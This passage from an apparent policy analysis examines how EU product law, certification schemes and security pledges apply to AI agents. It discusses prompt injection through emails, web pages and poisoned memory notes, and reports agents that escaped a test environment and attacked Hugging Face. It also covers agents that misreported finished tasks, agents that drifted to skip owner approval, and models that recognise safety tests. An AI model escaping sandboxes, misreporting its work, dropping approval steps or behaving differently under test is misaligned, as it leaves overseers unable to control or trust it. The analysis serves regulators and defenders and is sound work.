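The accord includes an outside auditor, which CISA never obtained for its pledge. It also seems to cover agents that a company is still testing, which EU product law mostly does not. But it has only six signatories. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell agents, have not signed, and neither have the many small companies that build agents on rented models.

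### Which principles carry over to learned behaviour

Secure defaults apply to agents almost unchanged, and so does least privilege, the rule that software should have only the access its task requires. Suppliers can provide both through ordinary code around the model, as they can most of the properties the CRA lists.

Users can undo these defaults by approving everything, but suppliers could borrow the pledge's idea of "seat belt chimes", reminders that nag people who have not switched on multi-factor authentication. A coding agent could show one when its user has turned off all approval prompts. The supplier could also publish the share of users who have turned them off, as signatories do for the share who use multi-factor authentication. Buyers would probably learn more about an agent's security in practice from that figure than from a certificate for its default settings.

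Transparency about flaws also works for AI agents, at least for specific attacks. In 2025 Microsoft published a CVE record for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract a company's data with a single email containing hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and the pledge would have required a record only if someone had already exploited the flaw.

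Eliminating a class of flaw is much harder when the weakness lies in how a model processes text. Parametrised queries work because the database receives commands and data separately. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page as one stream. Developers train models to give some of that text more authority, which makes a planted instruction less likely to succeed, but a model can still follow a command found anywhere in the stream.

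This also makes it hard to measure progress. In January 2025 NIST's AI staff reported on tests of an agent that ran on an Anthropic model. The strongest attack from an existing test set hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest new attack the testers developed did so in 81%. Models have improved a great deal since, but results still depend on which attacks are tested. Signatories of the pledge may choose how to demonstrate progress, so a company could have used the old test and reported only the lower rate.

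Designers can still remove this class of flaw from some products by limiting which abilities the agent can combine. One model reads a stranger's web page and can only fill in a form with fixed options, such as a date or a yes or no. A second model, which can send emails and open files, sees the completed form but never the page. A planted instruction can still produce a wrong date, but it cannot make the second model send the user's files to anyone. This design resembles parametrised queries. It works well for an agent that books appointments but poorly for a coding agent, which has to read strangers' code in full to change it. Voluntary programmes could therefore push for this design where it fits, and for least privilege elsewhere.

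### Promises that nobody checks

Critics say that pledges are unverified and easy to reverse. Evidence on verification is limited, but customers can check some promised changes themselves. For example, Snowflake, a data storage company, announced that it would block password-only sign-ins by November 2025, and the security company Fortinet began to require that customers receive automatic security updates.

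It is much less clear that the pledge caused such changes. Several signatories, including the security company Claroty, said when they joined that they already met most of its goals. Other companies improved without signing. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026), a study of the 40 companies in Germany's main share index, found that 19 of them had a public programme for receiving vulnerability reports in 2023 and 29 had one at a later count. The number with a standard contact file for security researchers rose from 10 to 35. New EU rules were on the way during this period, and the study does not show what caused the rise, but it suggests that many American signatories would have published a disclosure policy anyway. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would compare how often attackers exploited the products of signatories and of similar companies that did not sign.

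The second complaint is harder to answer. Agencies collected the attestation form for less than two years before a four-paragraph memo made it optional, whereas undoing the CRA would take a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of EU governments. Supporters can reply that a security feature outlasts the programme that encouraged it. Snowflake, for example, is unlikely to bring back password-only sign-ins just because CISA lost staff. This is true of features that are built once, but an agent needs fresh testing whenever its model, tools or attackers change, and a company can stop testing without its customers noticing.

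Purchasing power also mainly protects the buyer. A bank has little reason to pay extra for an agent that leaves third parties' servers alone, and third parties such as Hugging Face have no contract that would let them demand it.

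## When changed behaviour makes a new product

A bank can contractually require its supplier to announce changes to an agent. For everyone else, EU product law uses the concept of substantial modification to determine when a changed product needs a new assessment.

Because agents change so often, the threshold for treating a changed agent as a new product matters more than it does for most software. If it is too low, makers may put off security fixes to avoid new assessments, and if it is too high, the CE mark will describe a product that customers no longer use.

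### Three tests

Under Article 3(30) of the CRA, quoted in Springflod's *Article 26 Guidance*, a change to a product already on the market is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the essential requirements in Part I of Annex I, or if it modifies the intended purpose for which the maker assessed the product. Part I lists the properties of the product itself, so a company that stopped testing its agent would breach Part II but would not have modified the product.

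Article 3(23) of the AI Act is similar, but it applies to high-risk systems and covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

The AI Act's definition draws on an older one in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The handbook is not binding, but Nannini and colleagues report that national authorities rely on it heavily. Its test for software has three conditions, all of which must be met.

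| | CRA, Article 3(30) | AI Act, Article 3(23) | Blue Guide, software test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Connected hardware and software | High-risk AI systems | Products under EU product rules in general |
| What has to change | Compliance with Part I of Annex I, or the intended purpose | Compliance with the high-risk requirements, or the intended purpose | The original functions, type or performance, and also the hazard or the level of risk |
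| Changes the maker foresaw | Exempt under recital 39 and the Commission's guidance | Exempt under the definition itself | Exempt under the first condition |
| Further condition | None | None | Somebody makes the changed product available or puts it into service |

If a company gives its product a new purpose without creating a new hazard or more risk, the change could be substantial under the CRA but not under the Blue Guide. The CRA's exemption for foreseen changes has a weaker legal basis than the AI Act's because it is in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A court could therefore decide that a change which affects compliance is substantial even if the maker foresaw it.

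In a new assessment, the maker can reuse tests and documents for the parts that the change did not affect. According to Orrick, the maker must reconsider the support period but need not start a new one. If someone else carries out the modification, that person may take over the maker's duties.

Nobody has to apply the AI Act's test yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The duties for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The AI Act's test will therefore apply to stand-alone systems nine days before most of the CRA's duties take effect.

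### Software updates and security fixes

According to Orrick's summary of the July 2026 guidance on the CRA, whether an update is substantial depends on whether it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risk profile or affects its compliance. In its March draft, the European Commission wants makers to judge an update by its effect on risk, regardless of its size. In one example, a maker adds a "remember me" function that keeps users logged in by storing a token on their device. A thief could steal the token, so this small update is substantial if the maker had not considered that risk.

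Even a large change may not make a new product if the maker's original risk assessment already covered it. For example, if a messaging app starts with one-to-one chats but its original assessment also covers group chats, the maker can add them later without a new assessment. The same applies to a factory monitoring system that arrives with its automatic controls switched off, provided the maker assessed the risks of switching them on and prepared safeguards.

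For cases in between, the draft suggests checking whether an update gives threats a new way in, makes new attacks possible, changes the likelihood of attacks the maker already knew about, or changes how much damage those attacks would do.

Security fixes are usually not substantial modifications, because they exist to reduce risk. The draft guidance's main example of an exception is a program that encrypts files on the user's own device. After finding a flaw, the maker removes this function and has the program send every file to the maker's server for encryption. Although the maker did this for security, the change creates a different product. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's final guidance extended the exception to fixes that increase existing risks in ways the maker had not foreseen, such as by materially altering data flows or adding interfaces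 that outsiders can reach.

This exception could matter a great deal for agents. A filter in ordinary code that blocks a planted-instruction attack is clearly a routine fix. Retraining or replacing the model is harder to classify, because either can change behaviour unrelated to the attack.

The draft compares each update with the original risk assessment, even though the maker must keep that assessment up to date. If updates were compared with the latest version instead, makers could add each new feature to the assessment just before releasing it, and no change would ever be unforeseen.

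### A home-network agent, one change at a time

Suppose a company starts selling a home-network agent in January 2028. The agent is software that runs on the owner's router, watches which devices join the network, blocks suspicious ones and answers questions such as why the television is slow. It uses a language model that the company rents. It has three tools, which list devices, block a device and restart the router. It asks the owner before blocking anything, and it forgets everything at the end of each session.

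The CRA covers this agent, but the AI Act's test does not, because managing a home network is not a high-risk use. To apply that test too, suppose the company also sells a version that serves as a safety component in a water utility's control network, which would probably be a high-risk use.

| Change | CRA | AI Act (water utility version) | Blue Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps notes between sessions | Substantial unless the original risk assessment covered it | Probably substantial unless planned | Substantial if unforeseen and riskier |
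| The company adds a tool that opens the network to outside access | Substantial unless foreseen | Substantial unless planned | Substantial unless foreseen |
| The company switches to a new underlying model | Unclear | Unclear unless planned | Unclear until somebody measures the risk |
| The company trains the model every month on customers' data | Starting the training is probably substantial, but later rounds may not be | Not substantial within limits set in advance | Unclear for the later rounds |

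The new memory resembles the "remember me" function because both store something an attacker can misuse. A visitor's device could give its name as "trusted printer, never block", and the agent might record this as fact. If the company's original assessment covered such attacks, and the company limited what a note can change and built in a way to erase notes, the memory resembles the group chats and needs no new assessment.

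Suppose the new tool opens a port on the router so that owners can view their security cameras while they are away. Outsiders can reach this interface, so under the CRA the tool is fairly clearly a substantial modification if the company had not foreseen it. The position is much less clear if the owner adds the tool. If an owner connects the agent to another company's smart door lock, the agent's maker has released nothing. Under the CRA, an outsider who modifies a product takes on the maker's duties only by also making it available on the market, which a homeowner does not do. The agent could therefore be substantially modified without anyone having to assess it again. Under the AI Act, the utility would be worse off than the homeowner, because a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

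The model swap is the hardest of the four. The company rents the model, so the model is probably outside the regulated product, and on a strict reading nothing in the product has changed. In one of the draft's examples, a maker replaces its own management of encryption keys with another company's service. The Commission considers this change substantial because the product now relies on a new third party. Switching from one rented model to another does not add a dependency of that kind.

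The company would have to measure the risk. Suppose it tries the same 1,000 planted instructions on both models, and the old model follows 30 while the new one follows 10. The new model is also better at using the router's tools, so each successful attack does more damage. The draft tells makers to consider both likelihood and impact but does not explain how to combine them when one falls and the other rises, and the other two tests don't help either.

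When the company starts training on customers' data, it begins to receive information from their homes, and attackers can corrupt the model through the data they feed it. Starting this training looks like a substantial modification unless the company had already assessed it. After that, each monthly round differs from the last only in the resulting weights. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, the company could set limits in advance, for instance that the agent must still detect 95% of the attacks in a fixed test, and rounds that stay within them would not be substantial modifications. It is uncertain whether a system retrained in batches "continues to learn", as Article 43(4) requires, but the AI Act's definition of substantial modification exempts changes the company planned anyway. The CRA has no equivalent of Article 43(4), so the company would have to rely on the guidance about foreseen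 changes.

### Drift without a release

A year later, the agent in one home has noted that its owner approves every block, and it has stopped asking. The company has not released anything. Article 3(30) refers simply to a change to the product, so these notes could count, but the guidance deals with repairs, spare parts and updates, which are all changes that someone makes, and nobody made this one. An authority would probably find it easier to order the company to correct the agent than to argue that the agent had become a new product.

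Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases under the AI Act. The first is adaptation the provider foresaw, such as choosing among documented tools, learning from the context of a session or looking up documents. This is not a substantial modification if the provider tested it and assessed its risks. The second is further training after release, which may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. The third and hardest is emergent drift, in which an agent may find uses for its tools that nobody anticipated, change through notes it accumulates over many sessions, combine tools to do things outside its documented purpose, or learn to get around human oversight.

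The agent that stopped asking seems to fall between the first case and the third, because the company foresaw the memory but may not have foreseen this result. A stricter reading, under which the company must have assessed the particular risk, fits the CRA draft better. If the company could instead claim that any effect of a foreseen feature is itself foreseen, one sentence about memory in the documentation would excuse almost anything.

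Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if it cannot tell when the agent's behaviour has left the limits it assessed. The provider has to show that the agent allows effective human oversight, is accurate and robust, and keeps adequate logs, and it has to monitor the agent after sale. They argue that it cannot show any of this without detecting such changes. They call this the current legal position, but they wrote in April 2026, before the postponement, so for stand-alone systems it cannot become the legal position before December 2027.

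They accept that a provider may sell an agent with unsolved problems if it has identified them and documented its safeguards, and can detect when those safeguards are failing. Their argument therefore depends on detection. Restricting the agent's abilities can make undetected drift less dangerous for security, but this helps less with the AI Act's other requirements. For example, a recruitment agent that can only rank applicants may still drift towards ranking older people lower.

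They ask providers for four things:

- snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, each with a version number;
- continuous measurement of its behaviour against the results of the conformity assessment;
- automatic alerts when behaviour moves beyond set thresholds;
- a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification.

The company could copy the home-network agent's notes once a week, load them into a test copy and measure how often that copy asks before blocking a device. The threshold must allow for chance, because a language model does not respond the same way every time. Suppose the agent asked in 98% of cases when the company assessed it. Even if that rate had not changed, the agent would ask in 95 or fewer out of 100 tests about once in twenty times, so a weekly test with an alarm at that level would produce two or three false alarms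 a year. If the agent asked in only 950 out of 1,000 tests, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Thresholds can therefore work for behaviour that the company knows it should measure, if it runs enough tests.

Drift is harder to catch when nobody thought to test for it. Nannini and colleagues point out that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so *k* tools over *n* steps give *k* to the power *n* sequences. A company could test all 81 sequences for three tools over four steps, but twenty tools over six steps give 64 million.

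Logs are the other source of evidence, and they have to record what actually happened because the agent's own account is not enough. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. In their view, none of the common software kits for building agents produces records good enough for the AI Act.

Snapshots also create a privacy problem because they include the agent's notes, which show who lives in a home and when they are out. Data protection law may require the company to delete these notes, but once it has deleted a snapshot, it cannot find out when the agent changed.

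### Whether two copies are the same product

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, treats substantial modification as a version of the old philosophical problem of when a changing thing stops being the same thing. In the paper's example, a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the maker retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to make it fairer to different age groups and changes how it explains its results. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the maker's oversight. The maker insists that it is still the same system, while many of the doctors want a new assessment.

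On Ferrario's account, a system remains the same if its function, its documented requirements and how well it meets them all stay the same. The new fairness constraints changed the requirements, so this is a new system unless the maker had planned for them. This is a clear way to read the AI Act, but if performance had to stay exactly the same, any measurable change, including an improvement, would make the system new. Somebody would have to decide how much change is too much, which is the same threshold problem again. Ferrario offers the framework as a way to think about audits, not as a tested procedure.

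Ferrario also asks whether two systems are the same at a given moment, which is a less familiar question and probably a more important one for agents. The AI Act has a test for whether one system stays the same over time, but none for this. The maker in the example had sold licences to twelve institutions, and if the hospital's copy has changed, it is unclear what that implies for the other eleven. Agents with memory make this problem common, because the agents in 10,000 homes will soon each have a different set of notes. Under the CRA guidance, all copies of a software version count as placed on the market on the same day, and an authority that downloads a fresh copy will find it always asks before blocking a device.

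Changes below the legal threshold can matter too. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) is about users who cannot tell why a system now gives a different answer to the same input. Suppose the home-network agent used to block every unknown tablet, but lets some join after a model swap. If tests show that the overall risk is no higher, the swap may need no new assessment, even though an owner who relied on the old behaviour is less safe and doesn't know it.

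They accept that companies can't stop updating, and can't report every change because users would stop reading the notices. They propose that companies tell users about a change once it passes a threshold, which would be lower than the one for a new assessment and would depend on what the particular user needs to know. For the home-network agent, this could be a one-line message that it no longer blocks unknown tablets automatically. The message would take little effort and is probably more useful to the owner than a revised declaration of conformity. The threshold also works for drift, if the company measures drift.

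### Plans for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the plan specifies which kinds of change the maker expects to make, and how it will make and test them so that the device remains safe and effective. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The FDA combines the plan with monitoring of the device in real use.

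In 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for updating it. In 2022 Congress wrote this approach into law. This shows that makers and the regulator can agree on such plans, but not that devices updated under them are as safe as devices the FDA has reviewed again. Showing that would take a comparison of their error rates over several years.

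Article 43(4) of the AI Act follows much the same logic, but the FDA reviews an American maker's plan before the device goes on sale, while in the EU the regulator usually has no part in the process. Nannini and colleagues expect the vast majority of stand-alone high-risk systems to go through internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. The provider would then also approve its own plan. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. Apple and Microsoft are among the members that supported the series. A provider could try to cover every future change in a few general sentences. The best protection against this is to require tests for whatever the plan covers, so that a broader plan takes more work to write.

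Such a plan suits a medical device well. Software that guides heart scans, for example, does one job, experts can judge whether its images are good enough, and the maker can list most of the changes it will want to make. A similar plan for the home-network agent could cover the monthly training and even the model swap. The company would commit to run a fixed set of attacks and a fixed set of ordinary tasks before each release, release only if the results stay within stated limits, and go back to the previous version if problems appear.

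Such a plan couldn't list the tools that owners will connect or the notes that the agent will write. It could set limits on them, for example that no note can remove the need for the owner's approval, and that a newly connected tool can only read data until the owner allows more. Limits like these suit an open-ended agent better than a list of expected behaviours, although each limit makes the agent less useful. A plan for a general-purpose assistant would probably be too vague to test, or would restrict the assistant so much that it wouldn't sell, because customers want it to do things that nobody has thought of yet.

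Plans also cover only one product at a time. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses four AI systems from different companies, and the first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its maker updates it under a plan announced in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the anaesthesia system and the system that warns of complications after surgery both use its scores, and their makers tested them on the old ones. These two systems may perform worse although nobody has changed them, and perhaps no single system has been substantially modified. Agents that pass work to other agents will often have the same problem.

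The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that they list changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical devices already does, and that they normally keep routine updates exempt. Companies that sell AI have an interest in that exemption, but so does anyone who wants quick security fixes. CERRE also suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check of whether many small updates have added up to a different product.

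This check could be the most practical idea for agents, because nobody would have to identify when the product changed. Once a year, the company would compare the current agent with the one it originally assessed, and the comparison could include copies that had accumulated a year of notes. CERRE developed the idea for updates to high-risk systems, so the EU would have to extend it to cover drift, and add it to the CRA to reach the home-network agent. CERRE warns that the check would add to compliance costs. For an agent with fifty releases a year, one thorough comparison might still be cheaper than fifty separate decisions about whether a release was a substantial change.

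## What a security certificate can attest about an agent

Comparing an agent with its first version every year requires a method for testing agents. The best-established method for testing product security is Common Criteria, an international standard under which independent laboratories have evaluated smart cards, passports and operating systems since the late 1990s. The EU based its own certification scheme, the EUCC, on this standard, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the scheme's rules. Any hardware or software maker can apply for a certificate but cannot certify its own product.

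### How an evaluation works

The maker first writes a security target, which defines the version and the parts of the product that the laboratory will examine, the threats the product faces, and what it does about them. The maker of a bank card might claim, for example, that nobody can extract the card's secret key, even by measuring its power consumption. The laboratory checks the design, runs its own tests and tries to break the claimed protections. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which ENISA publishes.

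The laboratory tries to break in at one of five levels of effort. Levels 1 and 2 lead to a certificate with "substantial" assurance, and levels 3 to 5 lead to "high" assurance. Software makers can rarely go above level 3, because the Commission reserves levels 4 and 5 almost entirely for smart cards and tamper-resistant hardware.

Evaluators score each attack by adding points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. In the general Common Criteria table, an attack that scores below 10 is within reach of a "basic" attacker, and a product open to such an attack fails at every level. Suppose that breaking into a router takes an expert (6 points) a month (4 points), with public information and an ordinary computer (0 points). The total is 10, so the router passes at level 2. If an AI agent later lets a proficient person (3 points) do the same in a day (0 points),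 the total falls to 3 and the router fails.

Common Criteria therefore includes a variable for the adversary, which Mayoral-Vilches could not find in the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). But the certificate reflects a stronger adversary only after someone adds up the points again.

### Patches and new attacks

Products sold with reference to an EUCC certificate must be "strictly identical" to the certified one. If the maker changes the product, the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that may reduce the assurance the certificate expresses. A minor change needs only a maintenance report, but after a major one the laboratory must re-evaluate the product, reusing any earlier results that still apply.

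The Commission's examples of major changes include repairing an exploitable vulnerability, so a customer could have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. A maker can reduce this problem by having its patching process evaluated along with the product. It can then release a patch for a critical flaw immediately, while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. A patch to code outside the evaluated part does not affect the certificate. In both cases the maker has five working days to report the patch.

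A certificate normally lasts up to five years. If somebody discovers a new attack in that time, the maker must analyse whether it defeats the certified claims. The maker may leave a flaw unrepaired if only attackers above the certified level could use it, but must keep monitoring it. If attackers at or below that level could use the flaw and the maker cannot repair it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

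The EUCC allows reassessment even of products that have not changed. A maker can ask the laboratory to repeat its attacks with current methods, and the certification body can start a review itself for "justified reasons". If the product fails, it loses the certificate or gets one with a narrower scope. This is probably the closest thing in EU law to the continuous conformity that Mayoral-Vilches wants, but the EUCC does not require reassessment at set intervals.

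A coding agent would fit this scheme badly if its maker tried to certify all of it. If the maker claimed that the agent never follows planted instructions, one reliable attack that the maker could not fix would end the certificate, so a sensible maker would not make the claim. Fifty releases a year would require fifty reports on the effects of changes, and the certification body may treat several minor changes together as a major one. Copies of the agent would be identical when sold but would soon hold different notes.

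### Who checks a product under the CRA

Most makers don't need a certificate under the CRA. The Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) sets the type of assessment by a product's core function.

| Category | Examples | Who assesses | Agents that might belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software | The maker | A coding agent |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, network management systems | The maker if it fully applies a listed standard, otherwise usually a notified body | A browser with a built-in agent |
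| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion prevention systems | A notified body, or a certification body under a suitable EU scheme | An agent whose main job is to block intruders |
| Critical | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | As for class II, unless the Commission makes a certificate compulsory | Probably none |

The home-network agent could fall into either important class, depending on whether an authority decides its main purpose is to manage the network or to keep intruders out. Makers of free and open-source software in the important classes may assess it themselves if they publish their technical documentation.

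The coding agent stays in the ordinary category even though it can run commands on a developer's computer and change software that thousands of people will use. Including a browser would not change this, because a product does not become important just by containing an important component. But the Commission can add categories to the important list, and one of the criteria is whether a product could disrupt or control many other products through direct manipulation. Agents that administer other systems seem to meet this criterion. The Commission could therefore tighten the assessment of such agents without a new law, though makers would normally get at least 12 months to adapt.

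A high-risk AI product that meets the CRA's requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, as long as the maker shows in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection the AI Act requires. The AI Act's rules on accuracy and robustness still apply.

A maker that relies on this link still has to consider attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, but often no one else will check that it has. The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure, which for most stand-alone systems is internal control. The CRA's stricter procedure replaces it only for the cybersecurity of important and critical products that need an outside assessor. A recruitment agent that customers install would therefore usually get no outside check. An agent that they use only through a website generally falls outside the CRA and cannot use the link, so its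 provider has to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement directly.

### Standards that leave agents out

The European standards body ETSI put 17 product standards for the CRA into its approval process in August 2026, according to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026). The standards follow the Act's list of important products, which has no category for AI agents as such. The nearest entries are virtual assistants for smart homes and browsers, the latter because of how the Commission has described them.

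The Commission's description of browsers includes those with an AI agent, and for a time the draft standard did too. When a participant at a March 2026 meeting asked whether the definition covered "agentic things", the organisers read out a scope that did, according to the *Proposal for Foundational Structural Re-Alignment of EN 304-617* (2026) by W3C, the web standards consortium. The drafting group reached consensus on a text in July. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), the draft it sent out for comments and voting in August, quotes the Commission's description in full but places browsers with AI agent integration out of scope.

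ETSI gives no reason, but a technical one is plausible. Browsers protect users mainly by keeping websites apart. In the architecture ETSI describes, each site typically runs in its own closed process, and one site cannot read another's stored data. An agent that reads a recipe site and then orders the ingredients through its owner's supermarket account deliberately carries information between sites. A browser could pass every test of this separation while its agent followed an instruction hidden in the recipe.

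Excluding these browsers from the standard makes their assessment stricter. They remain important products in class I, and without a standard to follow, their makers will probably need a notified body. That body will have to decide for itself what makes an agent secure, and two bodies could decide differently. A company might avoid this by selling the browser without the agent and offering the agent as an extension. The browser would then fit the standard, and the company could argue that the extension is ordinary software that it may assess itself.

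Public comments on the browser draft closed on 27 October 2026, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 304 617 V1.0.0* (2026). W3C's technical architecture group had prepared a review but could not submit it through ETSI's system and gave up in November (W3C TAG, *Other Spec Review*, 2026). The outcome of the vote is not yet public.

The general standards, which apply to every product, matter more for coding agents. IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, lists the deadlines for the CRA standards, and Applus+ Laboratories, a testing company, tracks their progress.

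| Standard | Deadline | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and risk management (EN 40000-1-2) | 30 August 2026 | Voting finished, publication expected in November |
| Vulnerability handling (EN 40000-1-3) | 30 August 2026 | Makers can already work from a draft |
| Product standards, such as the one for browsers | 30 October 2026 | Browser draft through public comment |
| Generic security requirements (EN 40000-1-4) | 30 October 2027 | Still in development |

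The standard on generic security requirements will let makers test for the properties in Part I of Annex I, and it is due six weeks before most of the Act's duties begin. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. In mid-2026 the guide cyberresilienceact.eu reported that the Commission had cited none. The Commission announced on 18 November that the first CRA standard had been published, a step that comes before citation.

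The maker of a coding agent can still assess its own product without the standard, but it will have to work out what each requirement means for an agent and justify its interpretation. Careful companies will probably do this well, while careless ones will have more room to choose an interpretation that suits them.

The AI Act's own draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, comes closer to the subject. Nannini and colleagues report that it identifies as a risk agents that can run any code, and that it addresses where in a system to enforce an agent's privileges. But the main catalogues of attacks on agents appeared too late for its drafters to use. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report by the Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded that the standards for the AI Act "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

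A dedicated EU certificate for agents would need a new scheme under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and the EUCC scheme took more than four years to prepare. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Act under which new schemes would normally take 12 months. The European Parliament and EU governments must agree to the revision, and 2026 minutes of a Commission expert group still list it as a proposal. Methods for evaluating the security of AI agents are also at an early stage. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, notified other standards bodies only in December 2025 that it was starting a technical report on them.

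### Certifying the limits instead

A maker does not have to wait for a special scheme, because the EUCC allows a laboratory to evaluate only part of a product as long as the certificate makes this clear. The maker of the coding agent could leave out the language model and certify the ordinary software that controls what the model can do.

| Possible claim | How a laboratory could test it | What the claim leaves out |
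|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open files outside the project folder without the user's approval | Send forbidden requests straight to the access control, without using the model | Damage inside the folder |
| The system logs every action, and the agent cannot alter the log | Compare the log with what happened on the computer, then try to delete entries | Whether anybody reads the log |
| A stop command ends all activity within five seconds | Give the command while the agent is running many programs at once | Emails already sent and code already uploaded |

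The strongest reason to certify only the limits around an agent, such as its access control, is that they would stay the same while the agent changed. The agent could collect notes for a year without altering the access control. Under the EUCC's patching rules, the maker could even replace the model, report this as a change outside the evaluated part, and keep the certificate. The laboratory would first have to verify that changes to the model cannot weaken the certified limits.

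Smart cards are a precedent, because some accept new applications after the bank or phone company has issued them, and no laboratory can test every application in advance. Laboratories instead certify the platform that keeps the applications apart. The EUCC allows composite evaluation, in which a product built on a certified component can reuse that component's evaluation results. One company could have a sandbox certified, and many small agent makers could build on it.

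Limits like these also fit Nannini and colleagues' advice that a provider should begin by listing everything its agent can do to the outside world, including the data it moves and the systems it connects to. Making that list would be most of the work of writing a security target.

The main objection is that an agent may attack its own limits. An application on a smart card does not try to break out unless somebody programmed it to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from a closed test environment. If a maker replaces a model with a much more capable one, the access control faces a stronger adversary although its code is the same. The Commission counts a change in a product's environment as major if it may reduce assurance, so such a swap should probably lead to a new evaluation after all. Laboratories could reduce the problem by testing the limits against human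 experts and the best available attacking agents, not just the model the maker currently uses.

Another objection is that the limits, like any sandbox, do not prevent harm the agent does using its permissions, such as uploading bad code. The evaluated part also excludes other companies' services. If the agent asks a cloud service to delete a database, the log records the request, but only the cloud service's own limits can prevent the deletion.

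Buyers may not notice these gaps. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed and non-hostile users, so the certificate was weak evidence about attacks from the internet. The EUCC now requires certification reports to set out the conditions of use and the threats that the evaluated functions do not counter. A report on the coding agent could list planted instructions among those threats and state that the certificate applies only while the approval prompts are on, but a buyer who sees only the label on a website would not learn about either limit.

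### Why not certify behaviour as well?

A laboratory could test how the agent behaves and certify the result. If the agent misbehaved in none of 1,000 realistic tests, the laboratory could conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar tasks. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could still fail in up to about 3,000 of them, but the result would be useful to a buyer.

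The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the laboratory and at work. Unlike smart cards, some language models can tell when they are being tested. Since 2025, developers including Anthropic have reported that models wrote during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. A model that notices a test may not behave differently because of it. But if a laboratory cannot rule out a difference in behavior, it has measured only how the agent behaves when it suspects a test, and 10,000 more tests of the same kind would not help.

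Testers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on records of real work. This costs more and raises privacy problems, and testers may not be able to tell whether it worked. A model can also detect a test without any mention of it in its output.

Tests of the limits avoid most of this problem because they do not depend on how the model behaves. A tester can use a simple script to send the access control the same forbidden request a thousand times. The problem returns only if the laboratory has the agent itself try to break out, since an agent that recognises the test may not try very hard.

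For the coding agent, a certificate for the limits therefore seems worth having, but behaviour tests are better published as results with a date, a model version and a description of the tests. Buyers could compare those results between releases, and the maker would not have to promise that they will hold for five years.

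## Whether vulnerability duties can keep pace with machine discovery

A certificate for an agent's sandbox is useful only while somebody keeps finding and repairing the sandbox's flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) makes this the maker's job. As AI makes flaws cheaper to find, the maker's repair work grows with every discovery, because the CRA requires repairs even to flaws that nobody has attacked yet. The number of reports depends on attackers, since makers have to report a flaw once an attacker has used it.

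The CRA's reporting duty also covers older products that are exempt from most of the Act. If attackers exploit a flaw in a camera bought in 2024, the maker has to report the flaw, but the Act normally does not require the maker to fix it.

### What makers have had to report since September 2026

Makers must report a flaw once they become aware that a malicious actor has exploited it. It is unsettled whether an agent that nobody told to attack counts as a malicious actor. Makers must also report severe incidents, such as an intrusion that could put malicious code into the product.

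Orrick reports that the Commission reads "becoming aware" in line with EU guidelines on personal data breaches, under which an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. A maker can therefore check whether a customer's complaint is plausible before the clock starts, but it cannot wait to complete a full investigation. Once the maker is aware, Article 14 of the European Union's regulation sets three deadlines.

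| Deadline | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning that lists the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available | The same, and whether the maker suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what the maker has done, and what users can do | A first assessment of the incident, and the same information on measures |
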